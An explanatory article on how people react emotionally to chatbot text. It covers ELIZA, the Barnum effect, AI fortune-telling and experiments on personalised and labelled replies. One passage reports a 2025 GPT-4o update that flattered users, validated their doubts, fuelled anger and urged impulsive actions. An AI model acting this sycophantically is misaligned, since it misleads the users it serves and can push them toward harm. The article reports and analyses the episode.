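# Emotional reactions to personally relevant AI text, and emotional reliance on chatbots

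## What does it mean to react emotionally to, or rely on, an AI's words?

People sometimes laugh, cry or feel understood when they read text produced by a computer program, and some return to the program for comfort. Accounts of such reactions go back to the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. Chatbots built on generative AI, software that composes new text in reply to whatever a user writes, have since made such conversations common. Psychologists and computer scientists now study whether a moving reply leads readers to believe that the chatbot has a mind, makes them depend on it, or harms them.

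### ELIZA and the secretary

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program in full to dispel its magic. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for reassembling some of the parts. If a sentence contained "I am", the program could print "How long have you been" followed by the rest of the sentence, so "I am very unhappy these days" became "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule worked the same way whatever the remaining words meant. A slightly longer template turned "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". When the program found no keyword, it printed a remark with no content or reused something from earlier in the conversation.

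A separate file, called the script, contained rules of this kind. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. *Inventing ELIZA*, a 2026 book that grew out of the discovery of the original code in MIT's archives, distinguishes the ELIZA platform from DOCTOR, one script that ran on it, though people often call the combination ELIZA.

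Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, and that it protects the speaker's "sense of being heard and understood". The speaker also credits the other party with knowledge and insight.

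In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told the story that made ELIZA famous. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up an "illusion of understanding". In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he retold the story and drew a much stronger conclusion, that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, quote both accounts and point out that later writers often confuse the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" whose dialogue with ELIZA Weizenbaum printed. They add that drafts in the archive suggest someone tidied that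 dialogue before publication.

The anecdote is too weak to support the 1976 interpretation. The woman may have asked for privacy because the exchange had moved her, but she could equally well have asked because she did not want her employer reading over her shoulder. The published accounts do not include what she typed or what she thought of the replies, and by Weizenbaum's own account she knew she was typing to a program. Weizenbaum also told new users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and stay in that role, and he found that the replies deteriorated quickly when they left it.

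People still use the name "ELIZA effect". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

### How a present-day chatbot fits its text to one person

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It writes a reply one small piece at a time, and everything in its input affects each piece. How closely the reply fits a particular person therefore depends largely on what the input contains.

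The simplest ingredient of a personally relevant reply is the conversation so far. With each new message, the software also sends the model the earlier ones, or as many as fit. If a user mentions her father's death and an hour later asks for help planning Christmas, the reply may take into account that this is her first Christmas without him. ELIZA made almost no use of earlier messages. Weizenbaum conceded that in his published dialogue every machine reply except the last responded only to the sentence just before it, and that any continuity a reader noticed was an illusion.

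Stored memory carries details from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, instructions that the user has written, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a user who once mentioned liking Thai food later asks what to have for lunch. The system does not keep every detail, and it looks for old context only when that seems likely to improve a reply. It may show the user which sources it drew on, but OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete. A user therefore cannot always tell whether a fitting remark came from a stored fact or was a general statement that happened to apply. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, which show factual recall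 rising from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

The developer also writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. They can set a tone, forbid certain topics or assign a character. A companion app, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner, may use them to give the model a name, a life story and a fondness for the user. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions take priority when those from different parties conflict. It also states an intention to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site".

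Training on human preferences works differently, because it happens before the conversation and reflects what people like in general. Users or paid raters mark replies as better or worse, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. Since people tend to like replies that are warm and agree with them, this training can make a model too agreeable. OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they already felt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on sycophancy*, described a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal, changes to memory and other adjustments had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic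 when combined.

Personalisation is a system's use of information about a user, whether from the conversation or from stored memory. Personally relevant text is text that readers take to be about their own circumstances. Either can occur without the other. A newspaper horoscope can seem to fit a reader uncannily well without any personalisation, and a user may not notice that a lunch suggestion draws on a stored preference.

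### The terms

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or consciousness, to something that is not human. A man who snaps at a chatbot and then apologises because he thinks he has hurt it is anthropomorphising. If he apologises out of habit, as people do when they bump into a chair, it is less clear that he is. Freire and colleagues distinguish between attributing agency to a system, which covers planning and self-control, and attributing experience to it, which covers feeling and pain. For example, a user can trust a chatbot to plan a house move without thinking that it would mind being switched off.

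Emotional reliance means turning to an AI system for comfort, reassurance or company. Someone who describes a bad day at work to a chatbot each evening, and feels calmer afterwards, relies on it emotionally. The term does not imply disorder or harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in nearly the same way and reserves "overreliance" for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy.

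Attachment is a narrower idea, from the psychologist John Bowlby. *AI in Psychotherapy* (Neacșu, 2026) summarises his 1969 definition of attachment as an emotional bond in which a person seeks to be near the other, feels safe in the other's presence, explores the world from that secure base, and suffers when separated. A typical example is a toddler in a park who wanders off to play, runs back to a parent after a fall, and cries if the parent leaves. Whether a bond with software can meet all four conditions is disputed.

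Emotional dependence is reliance strong enough that a person feels a need for the system and distress without it. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire that includes the item "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" and another about sadness and anxiety at the thought of losing the emotional connection. A traveller who grows uneasy on a long flight because she cannot reach her chatbot would probably agree with both, but she would not if she were merely bored without it.

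Chatbot use is problematic when a person loses control of it, neglects other parts of life, or continues despite harm. These criteria concern behavior more than feeling, so a student who chats until three each morning, misses classes and repeatedly fails to cut down meets them whether or not he feels any affection for the chatbot.

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a media figure, such as a radio listener's sense that the morning presenter, who has never heard of them, is a friend. Neacșu extends the term to chatbots on the grounds that the user invests emotionally and the system does not. The term fits imperfectly, since a chatbot replies to each user and may mention details of that user's life, which no presenter does for every listener.

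### From a feeling to a harm

These ideas form a sequence in which a text moves a reader, who then credits its source with a mind, returns to it, comes to need it, and ends up better or worse off. Each step needs its own evidence, though both alarmed and enthusiastic accounts tend to skip from the first to the last. Tears or a rating can show that a text moved its reader. Finding out whether readers believe the system has a mind requires asking them what they think it is. Usage logs show whether they return, and distress when access stops is some evidence of need. A claim about harm or benefit requires some measure of a person's life, such as loneliness or sleep, and some idea of how that life would have gone without the chatbot.

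The sequence can stop anywhere. Someone may cry over an AI-generated eulogy for their dog and never open the application again, or talk to a chatbot every night while still regarding it as clever software. Behaviour is a poor guide to belief because, as Freire and colleagues argue, people may respond to a computer as though it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. The order can also reverse, as when someone who is already lonely starts with the need and has the emotional reaction later. The anecdote about Weizenbaum's secretary is weak evidence for the first link and provides very little for the others.

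Nguyen and colleagues found that behaviours relevant to overreliance on a chatbot often appeared without observable harm. They analysed 114 chat transcripts donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, after excluding transcripts that consisted only of role-played stories. Annotators looked separately for behaviours relevant to overreliance, such as deferring to the chatbot on important decisions, and for signs of harm. At least one such behaviour appeared in 63.2% of conversations, although only 9.8% of users' individual messages contained any. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations. Because the users volunteered their chats, these figures are weak evidence of how common either is among users at large. Transcripts also miss any harm that users didn't write about.

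Several of the reliance behaviours often occurred alongside harm, which means the two were correlated. Statisticians usually express the strength of a correlation as a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. A correlation alone doesn't establish the cause. Heavy reliance might damage a person's friendships, losing friends might drive a person to rely on a chatbot, or depression might cause both the reliance and the loss of friends.

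A randomised trial avoids this difficulty. Researchers assign people by chance, say to a month with a chatbot or a month without, so that the two groups are alike on average at the start. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference. However, a month of chatbot use under instructions may not resemble years of use by choice.

Studies measure loneliness, mood and the like on different scales, so researchers often report an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average, and the calculation is

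effect = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation.

If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the chatbot group ends 2 points lower, the effect is −0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd or 58th, a change few people would notice in a friend. A shift of 0.8 moves that person to about the 21st or 79th.

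### How it became a safety question

For decades, the ELIZA effect mainly concerned computer scientists and critics of technology. In August 2024, a leading developer, OpenAI, listed a version of it among the risks of its own product in the *GPT-4o System Card*. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and known risks. GPT-4o could listen and speak, and a short section titled "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance" warned that a human-like voice might make people more likely to treat the model as human and to trust it too much.

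OpenAI had little evidence of emotional bonds. During early testing, it noticed users writing things that might indicate one, such as "This is our last day together." The passage includes no count of such remarks and no measure of what the testers felt, and the tester who wrote that sentence could have been joking about the end of a contract. OpenAI said the instances appeared benign and called for studies over longer periods and with more varied users.

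Most of the passage is about possible future effects. Users might form social relationships with the model, by choice or because they have no alternative, and so need other people less. OpenAI thought this could help lonely people but could also affect healthy relationships. It said manners might change because the model lets users interrupt at any time, which people generally resent. It also observed that a system's ability to complete tasks and store key details about a user makes it an attractive product but could also lead to over-reliance and dependence.

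In the opening of its second post about the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It listed "emotional over-reliance" among the resulting safety concerns, along with mental health and risky behaviour, and admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch. The blogger lennxa reproduced the passage in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

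## Why does a generated message feel written for its reader?

Readers have trouble telling a remark tailored to them from one that would fit almost anyone, because they can judge how well it fits their own lives but seldom know how many other people it also fits. Psychologists documented people mistaking general descriptions for personal ones in personality tests and horoscopes, decades before chatbots could write such text.

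### Forer's classroom experiment

The American psychologist Bertram Forer described the classic demonstration in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, ambitions and personal characteristics. A week later he handed each student a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them taken from a newsstand astrology book. One was "Security is one of your major goals in life." Others described the reader as prone to self-criticism, or as sociable at some times and reserved at others.

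Forer's students rated from 0 to 5 how well the questionnaire had revealed their personality, and the average was about 4.3. They also judged each of the 13 statements in their sketch and accepted 10.2 on average. When Forer asked who thought the test had done a good job, nearly everyone raised a hand. He then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar in their sketch. Every hand went up, and the class laughed.

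People tend to accept statements that are true of most people as accurate descriptions of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. It is also called the Forer effect or the personal validation effect.

The students whom Forer's subtitle called gullible made a fairly narrow error. Most of the statements probably were true of most of them, but they wrongly took the fit as evidence that the questionnaire had discovered something. Forer also had no comparison group of students who received sketches a psychologist had really written about them, so we can't tell from the 4.3 rating whether a real sketch would have scored higher. In later experiments reviewed in Lee's (2024) *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a master's thesis at MIT, people often rated a description more highly when they believed it was personal than when they believed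 it was general, even though the wording was identical. They also found favourable descriptions truer and credited whoever had produced them with more skill.

Some arithmetic shows how little a writer needs to know. Suppose a message makes five statements about its reader, each holds for 80% of people, and whether one holds has no bearing on the others. Then

average number right = 5 × 0.8 = 4

chance that all five are right = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

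A typical reader finds four of the five statements correct, about 74% find at least four correct, and about a third find all five correct. Forer's students accepted 78% of his statements, close to the 80% assumed here.

Real statements are rarely independent. Someone who agrees that she is self-critical will probably also agree that she sometimes doubts her decisions. This overlap leaves the average at four correct statements out of five but makes it more common for all five to be right. In the extreme case, where all five are true of the same people, 80% of readers would find every statement right.

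### Made-up predictions from an "AI"

A psychologist had assured Forer's students that the test was sound. Lee examined what happens when the supposed authority is an AI system. Lee recruited 300 people online, and 238 completed the study and passed the attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. They then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly derived from astrology, one from personality psychology and one from an AI's analysis.

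The research team had in fact prepared all the predictions in advance. Half the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions, and the rest received unfavourable ones. The favourable AI text opened with the phrase "digital echo of your actions", then told readers that they invested rationally, understood their emotions about money well, and would do better than average in the long run. The unfavourable text called them impulsive and forecast below-average results. Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7, and the table gives the averages across all three supposed sources. The last column is calculated here from the spreads that Lee reports.

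| Rating | Favourable prediction | Unfavourable prediction | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 0.90 |
| Reliability | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.42 |

None of the texts used any information about their readers, yet favourable predictions raised the sense of personalisation by almost a full standard deviation. Lee estimates from a statistical model that favourable predictions seemed 42% more personalised, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1 and has no true zero.

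Ratings of the unfavourable predictions averaged slightly below the midpoint of 4, so people did not simply believe every prediction they were given. Flattery may have made them less critical of the favourable ones. Most of them may also have already considered themselves sensible with money, so the favourable text agreed with what they believed and the unfavourable text contradicted it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how each person judged their own investing before reading the prediction.

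In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) compared predictions supposedly based on AI, astrology and personality, using the same participants. They estimated that the astrology version scored 0.66 points lower on validity than the AI version, while the personality version scored about the same as the AI one. Scores for good and bad news differed by 1.19 points, nearly twice the gap between AI and astrology, and this difference was similar for all three sources. The supposed source therefore had some effect on how valid a prediction seemed, but the prediction's content mattered more.

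Lee and colleagues put more emphasis on another result, that people who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's. They present this as a sign of "rational superstition", but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the sample texts, the three versions make the same claims about the reader and differ only in their opening lines and the phrase that names the source. Anyone who considered herself a careful investor therefore had a reason to agree with all three, whatever she thought of astrology.

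People who scored 20 points higher on a paranormal belief scale, where scores ran from 15 to 95, rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid on average. This link does not depend on comparing near-identical texts. The researchers found no clear relationship between perceived validity and an analytic thinking style. People more interested in their own future investing rated the predictions as more valid, by 0.27 points for each step on a five-point interest scale.

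### Asking DeepSeek for a fortune

Many people care more about love and exams than about investing. In early 2025, large numbers of young people in China began asking chatbots about their love lives and exams. They usually type in their date, hour and place of birth and tell the model to act as a master of Bazi, a traditional Chinese system for reading a person's fate from their time of birth. Many used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that was free and easy to access.

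*Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on posts about the practice from two social media platforms, RedNote and Weibo. The researchers used search terms that paired model names with words such as "fortunetelling", "metaphysics" and "choice". They took the top 200 RedNote results for each pair and gathered Weibo posts by hand. After they discarded advertisements and irrelevant posts, 1,045 remained, 859 of them from RedNote. Two researchers labelled the posts.

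Of these posts, 60.77% were positive about AI fortune-telling and 6.32% were negative. In 34.45%, users were surprised that a prediction had matched reality. Another 14.45% joked about the result. One user, told that true love would arrive this year, asked the chatbot to calculate the man's phone number too. Users expressed scepticism in 36.08% of posts, often because they suspected the chatbot was being nice on purpose, and trust in 28.42%. The researchers labelled attitude, emotion and credibility separately, so the same post could be positive, funny and sceptical at once, and users could evidently enjoy a reading without believing it.

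In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied comments on RedNote (Xiaohongshu). They searched for "DeepSeek" together with *xuanxue*, an internet term for mystical practices that helps users avoid the platform's filters, and collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments up to 10 April 2025. They used a DeepSeek model to label the entries, after finding moderate to substantial agreement between its labels and those of two people on 224 comments. About 42.8% of the entries expressed belief in the readings and 17.8% expressed disbelief. The rest were neutral or unclear, often because the conversation had changed subject. Among entries that expressed either view, roughly 71% expressed belief.

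Some of the reported hits are much more specific than anything in Forer's sketch. One commenter wrote, "It even knew I transferred schools in fourth grade." But a long reading contains many guesses, and commenters usually mention only the best one. They also rarely show what they had typed beforehand. A chatbot that recommends finance to a finance student may have made a lucky guess, or the student may have mentioned the degree earlier.

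Li and colleagues point out that posting adds another layer of selection, because people have more reason to write about an astonishing success than about a dull failure. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether they will pass an exam, and its answers are no better than coin tosses, so 5,000 people get a correct answer and 5,000 a wrong one. If 6% of the first group and 2% of the second post about it, the platform receives 300 success stories and 100 complaints, and three quarters of the posts describe a correct prediction.

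The platform's feed then selects further, favouring posts that attract attention. The posts in Lin's sample averaged 620 likes each, so they were hardly typical, and taking the top search results would tend to favour popular ones. People who think fortune-telling is nonsense mostly never ask or post. Professional fortune-tellers push somewhat the other way, leaving comments that call DeepSeek inaccurate to attract customers. Still, the 60.77% and the 42.8% describe what people wrote in public. They don't measure what share of users were impressed, let alone how many predictions came true.

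People also select answers in private, before anyone posts. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 users and observed online communities for three weeks, archiving 1,842 posts and interactions. They found people repeating a question, sometimes with small changes, until they liked the answer. A 52-year-old business owner said, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." If one reading in four would satisfy him, five attempts give him a 76% chance of getting at least one he likes. The reading he keeps will closely fit his hopes, even though the system may not have tailored it to him.

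Other users test a chatbot by repeating the question. Li and colleagues quote people who entered the same birth details twice, received contradictory fortunes and lost faith. Some compared several chatbots and took matching answers as a sign of accuracy. This is a poor check because models trained on similar texts can produce the same traditional reading of a birth chart whether or not its predictions are true.

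Readers can make even a single vague reading personal by supplying details from their own lives. Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 users. When the chatbot advised one of them to "pay attention to your kidneys", the user connected this to a habit of staying up late and resolved to do it less. Seventeen interviewees noticed that the model adapted its answers to their tone and expectations. Two of them said they expected this or were glad of it because it gave them confidence, while two others would have preferred a neutral tone.

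Seventeen participants also asked a chatbot about something in their own lives during the interview, and rated their confidence in the outcome before and afterwards on a scale from 0 to 100%. Five did not change their rating. Lin and colleagues report an average shift of 9.53 points and a maximum of 30. The study had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about their question without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the shift the fortune-telling caused. Users who described past decisions mostly said that a reading had affected when they acted. One, who was close to resigning but worried about their prospects, stayed in the job after the chatbot advised against quitting that year.

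Readings can comfort people who do not believe in them. A student preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam told Li and colleagues that the readings made her less anxious, even though she did not believe they were real. She described them as a crutch.

### Stories built around the reader's own situation

Lee found that people perceived personalisation even when there was none. Two other teams gave readers personalised stories, which a model wrote based on each reader's own difficulties.

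Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Perfectly to a Tee*, recruited 346 people aged 18 to 25: 174 online crowdworkers and 172 students on a computer science course. Each participant chose one of six troubling thoughts, such as worry about the future or a sense of achieving less than other people, described their situation in their own words, and then read a randomly assigned type of story. One group read a human-written story about the same thought from an earlier mental health programme. Young crowdworkers had written the programme's stories from experience, and researchers had edited them.

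The other group read a story by OpenAI's GPT-4. The model received the participant's description and the human-written story, with instructions to write a first-person account of no more than 250 words and not to add any advice that the original lacked. Participants in both groups knew only that the story showed how someone might deal with a situation like theirs.

The researchers expected the generated stories to seem less authentic than the human-written ones, but found no significant difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, crowdworkers rated the generated stories 4.92 on average and the human-written stories 5.03. Students rated them 4.29 and 4.34, respectively. These results don't establish that the two kinds seemed equally authentic, because the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference among crowdworkers could be about half a point in favor of the human-written stories.

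The generated stories did better on other qualities. Crowdworkers thought these stories conveyed a lesson more clearly, prompted more reflection and struck a better balance between hope and realistic struggle. Among students, only the difference in reflection was statistically significant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that the generated stories seemed more relatable and did more to weaken belief in the troubling thought.

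In their comments, some people who received a human-written story said its themes were so universal that they doubted its authenticity. Generated text also drew criticism, and "robotic" was one of the labels the researchers used to sort comments. They concluded that designers should work on wording and tone and avoid implausible details.

The better ratings can't be clearly attributed to personalisation, because the experiment changed two things at once. The generated stories included the reader's circumstances and were written by a fluent language model. GPT-4 might have improved the originals without knowing anything about the reader. Because the prompt included the participant's own account, some of the resemblance may also have come from the model rewording that account.

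Quan, Olalere and colleagues (2026), in *When a Story Feels Like Mine*, guarded against such echoes by telling their model not to reuse a participant's exact wording. In a laboratory, 31 people aged 61 to 82 each read four stories generated by GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Two stories were personalised and two were the same for everyone. In each pair, one story used gentle, self-directed humour and the other was serious, so the researchers could study personalisation and humour separately and together. They presented all four stories as posts by older adults in online communities and did not mention AI.

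Before reading, participants answered questions about a health habit they wanted to start or keep up, including what got in the way and why the habit mattered to them. The software used these answers to work out what kind of support each person needed. It then usually picked a strategy from a library of 36, and it wrote a story about someone with a similar difficulty who made modest progress. In the researchers' example, a person who struggles to keep walking regularly receives a story built around the "two-day rule", which usually means never skipping a habit two days in a row.

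Personalised stories seemed more relatable and relevant. Humour could make a story more engaging, but on its own it did not increase empathy with the narrator or make the story more relatable. Personalisation helped more among people who liked humour less. However, everyone scored at least 5 out of 7 on that question, and the average was 6.32, so the comparison is between people who like humour and people who like it a great deal. This finding needs repeating because the study had 31 participants and ran many exploratory tests.

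The comparison stories also favoured personalisation, because both were about eating habits and a balanced diet. A participant whose problem was walking had an obvious reason to find them less relevant, and an ordinary printed story about walking might have closed much of the gap. Quan and colleagues show that readers find a story about their own problem more relevant than one about somebody else's, but they provide less evidence of how much the finer details add.

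### A message taken apart

Chatbot replies usually mix generic and tailored sentences. Suppose a nurse called Marta tells a chatbot that she applied to become ward manager, that a colleague she had trained got the job, and that she feels stupid for trying. The chatbot also has a stored memory from last spring, when she nearly gave up a night course but then finished it. It replies in five sentences.

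To compare the sentences, define the specificity of a statement as how much likelier it is to fit this reader than anyone else:

specificity = chance that it fits this reader ÷ chance that it fits a randomly chosen person

A specificity of 1 means that the statement fits Marta no better than it fits a stranger. The percentages below are invented, like Marta.

| Sentence in the reply | Where it came from | Fits Marta | Fits a random adult | Specificity |
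|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The job went to someone you trained." | Repeated from the user | 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| "You are probably dreading your next shift together." | Inferred | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| "Last spring you almost quit your night course, and then you finished it." | Retrieved from memory | 100% | 0.5% | 200 |
| "You judge yourself more harshly than you would judge a friend." | True of nearly everyone | 80% | 80% | 1 |
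| "You often look calmer than you feel." | True of nearly everyone | 80% | 80% | 1 |

Marta learns nothing from the most specific sentence, because she had typed it a minute earlier. High specificity shows that a sentence fits her in particular, but she also has to ask whether she supplied the information herself. She can check this easily while her words are still on the screen. The night course is harder to check because she may have forgotten mentioning it months ago, and she could then think the system had worked it out.

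Only the sentence about the next shift goes beyond what Marta has said and could easily be wrong. Even so, how specific it is depends on whom she is compared with. Among people who have just lost a promotion to a colleague they trained, perhaps 60% dread the next shift together. Compared with them, the specificity falls from 12 to 1, so the sentence is a Barnum statement that fits a small group. A newspaper horoscope has to suit everyone born in the same month, but a chatbot can use a few typed details to choose a much narrower group and write what is usually true of its members.

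The two generic sentences may also seem more personal because they appear alongside specific ones. By the time Marta reads that she judges herself harshly, the reply has already been right about her job and her course, so she may assume that this remark rests on the same knowledge. This is a guess that none of these experiments tested. A generic sentence can still be useful. Marta may well be too hard on herself, and hearing so might help her even though the remark would apply equally to the colleague who got the job.

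To test how much of the reply was specific to Marta, researchers could remove the repeated and remembered facts, shuffle what is left with replies to four other people who had missed a promotion, and ask her to pick out her own. She would have a one in five chance of guessing correctly. If people like Marta did no better than that, the remaining text would suit disappointed applicants in general. Neither Bhattacharjee and colleagues nor Quan and colleagues ran the equivalent check, which would have been to give readers a generated story written for somebody else with a similar problem.

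## How strongly do people react, and does it matter that a machine wrote it?

The strength of a reader's reaction doesn't depend only on how well a text fits their life, since they can cry at a generic sentence of the kind behind the Barnum effect and feel nothing at a message that describes them exactly. Evidence about how strongly people react comes mainly from their own descriptions and from experiments in which people rate a text after being told, truly or falsely, who wrote it.

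### First-hand accounts

In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues asked 270 adults who regularly used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support to describe one such occasion and how they had felt about it. A 20-year-old man wrote that ChatGPT had responded "like a human who genuinely cared about the loss of my father". This led him to open up more, even though he sensed no real human was behind the messages. Many others felt relieved, calm or grateful, but some were embarrassed. A 23-year-old woman said, "I felt like a loser and felt rather empty", because she had chosen to talk to something that was not sentient. A few found the replies cold, especially when ChatGPT urged them to seek medical help.

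Only one of the 270 people rated ChatGPT as not helpful at all, but the researchers had excluded anyone who had used it for support only once or twice. That would leave out people who tried it, felt nothing and soon gave up.

Smaller studies contain similar descriptions. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. Some spoke of healing from trauma and loss, and two of the study's themes were "emotional sanctuary" and "joy of connection". In Reddit posts analysed in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), users were surprised at how well ChatGPT supported them, sometimes when they had not asked for support. But *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* describes a Reddit user who felt better only briefly after consulting a chatbot, while the uncertainty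 behind the worry remained.

People who work on these systems also have emotional reactions to them. In September 2023 Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, posted that she had just had "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with ChatGPT about stress and had felt heard and warm (reproduced in Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI employee had a heartfelt conversation with ChatGPT*, 2023). She was using the new voice mode, so the voice may have contributed as much as the words, and she was also recommending her employer's product.

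*Remember You* (2026) describes bereaved people who use "deadbots", chatbots that imitate the person they have lost. Users valued being able to release their feelings privately at any hour. One had told a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend replied, "What's done is done". Another called the deadbot a crutch. Because a deadbot replies, unlike a photograph or a grave, users could address matters they had left unfinished with the dead person. They were also wary of depending on it, and malfunctions reminded them that they were talking to software.

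*Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) draws on posts by users of the companion app Character.AI. One user made a chatbot of a dead dog and found it difficult, because the dog had hardly ever barked and the attempt "made me miss her". Another compared the practice to talking at a grave and imagining the reply. Others were disgusted, and one called a chatbot of a dead child "nasty as hell".

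Something other than the chatbot's text can cause the emotion. The dog's owner grieved while making the chatbot. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), a user said that time with her chatbot sometimes made her "truly sad" because it reminded her of the human contact she lacked. Putting a loss into words can also affect people before any reply arrives. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) cites an experiment in which people benefited emotionally from disclosing their feelings over a 25-minute conversation, whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human.

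### What self-reports can show

These accounts do not show how often people cry or laugh. Luo and colleagues sorted the answers about feelings into five themes, including relief and embarrassment, but none concerned tears or laughter. Lin and colleagues' count of jokes about AI fortune-telling is slightly more relevant, but people can write a joke without laughing.

Researchers can record physical reactions directly. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory experiments that track people's eye movements and facial expressions as they view adverts with labels such as "AI generated". Those adverts are images and videos, and viewers don't expect them to refer to their private lives. Recording people in the same way as they read a chatbot's reply could show which sentence came just before they smiled or cried. Researchers would still have to ask them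 why, because people cry from grief, relief or tiredness.

Self-report is therefore the best evidence of what a reaction meant to the person who had it, but weaker evidence of how strong it was. People forget, and those who feel ashamed of confiding in a chatbot may play down how much it affected them. Diaries depend less on memory. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diary entries and chat transcripts from 24 frequent users and interviewed them, so they could compare what people remembered with what had happened. Ratings are also hard to compare between people, because one person's 6 out of 7 may describe the same feeling as another person's 4. Random assignment largely solves this for comparisons between groups.

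### Separating the words from the label

A reader's rating of a reply can depend on both what it says and who the reader thinks wrote it. To separate these effects, researchers sometimes have to lie to readers about who wrote the reply.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had participants describe a difficult situation in their own lives. Each then received a reply written either by Microsoft's Bing Chat or by another person, with a label that named AI or a human as the author. Some labels were true and some were false, which gave four combinations. From the average rating in each combination, one can calculate

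effect of the words = rating of AI-written replies − rating of human-written replies, averaged over both labels

disclosure penalty = rating under the human label − rating under the AI label, averaged over both kinds of reply

gap when labels are true = effect of the words − disclosure penalty

The last line compares an AI reply with a human reply when readers know the source of each, which is the choice people usually face outside a laboratory.

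People felt more heard by replies Bing Chat wrote than by replies humans wrote, but they felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. In USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak says the two effects were of similar size and essentially cancelled out, so people felt about equally heard by either source when the labels were true. The AI replies focused on emotional support without adding many practical suggestions, and people who received them felt more hopeful and less distressed. People reported some unease when they learned that the source was AI. The label's negative effect was smaller among those who already felt positive about AI. The human repliers had no training, so the result does not show that Bing Chat equals a good counsellor or a close friend.

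In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) varied only whether AI-generated replies were labelled as written by a human or an AI. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants read replies to their own emotional experiences. Those who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Participants who were told that a human had written the reply, but thought the human had used AI, also rated it as less empathic.

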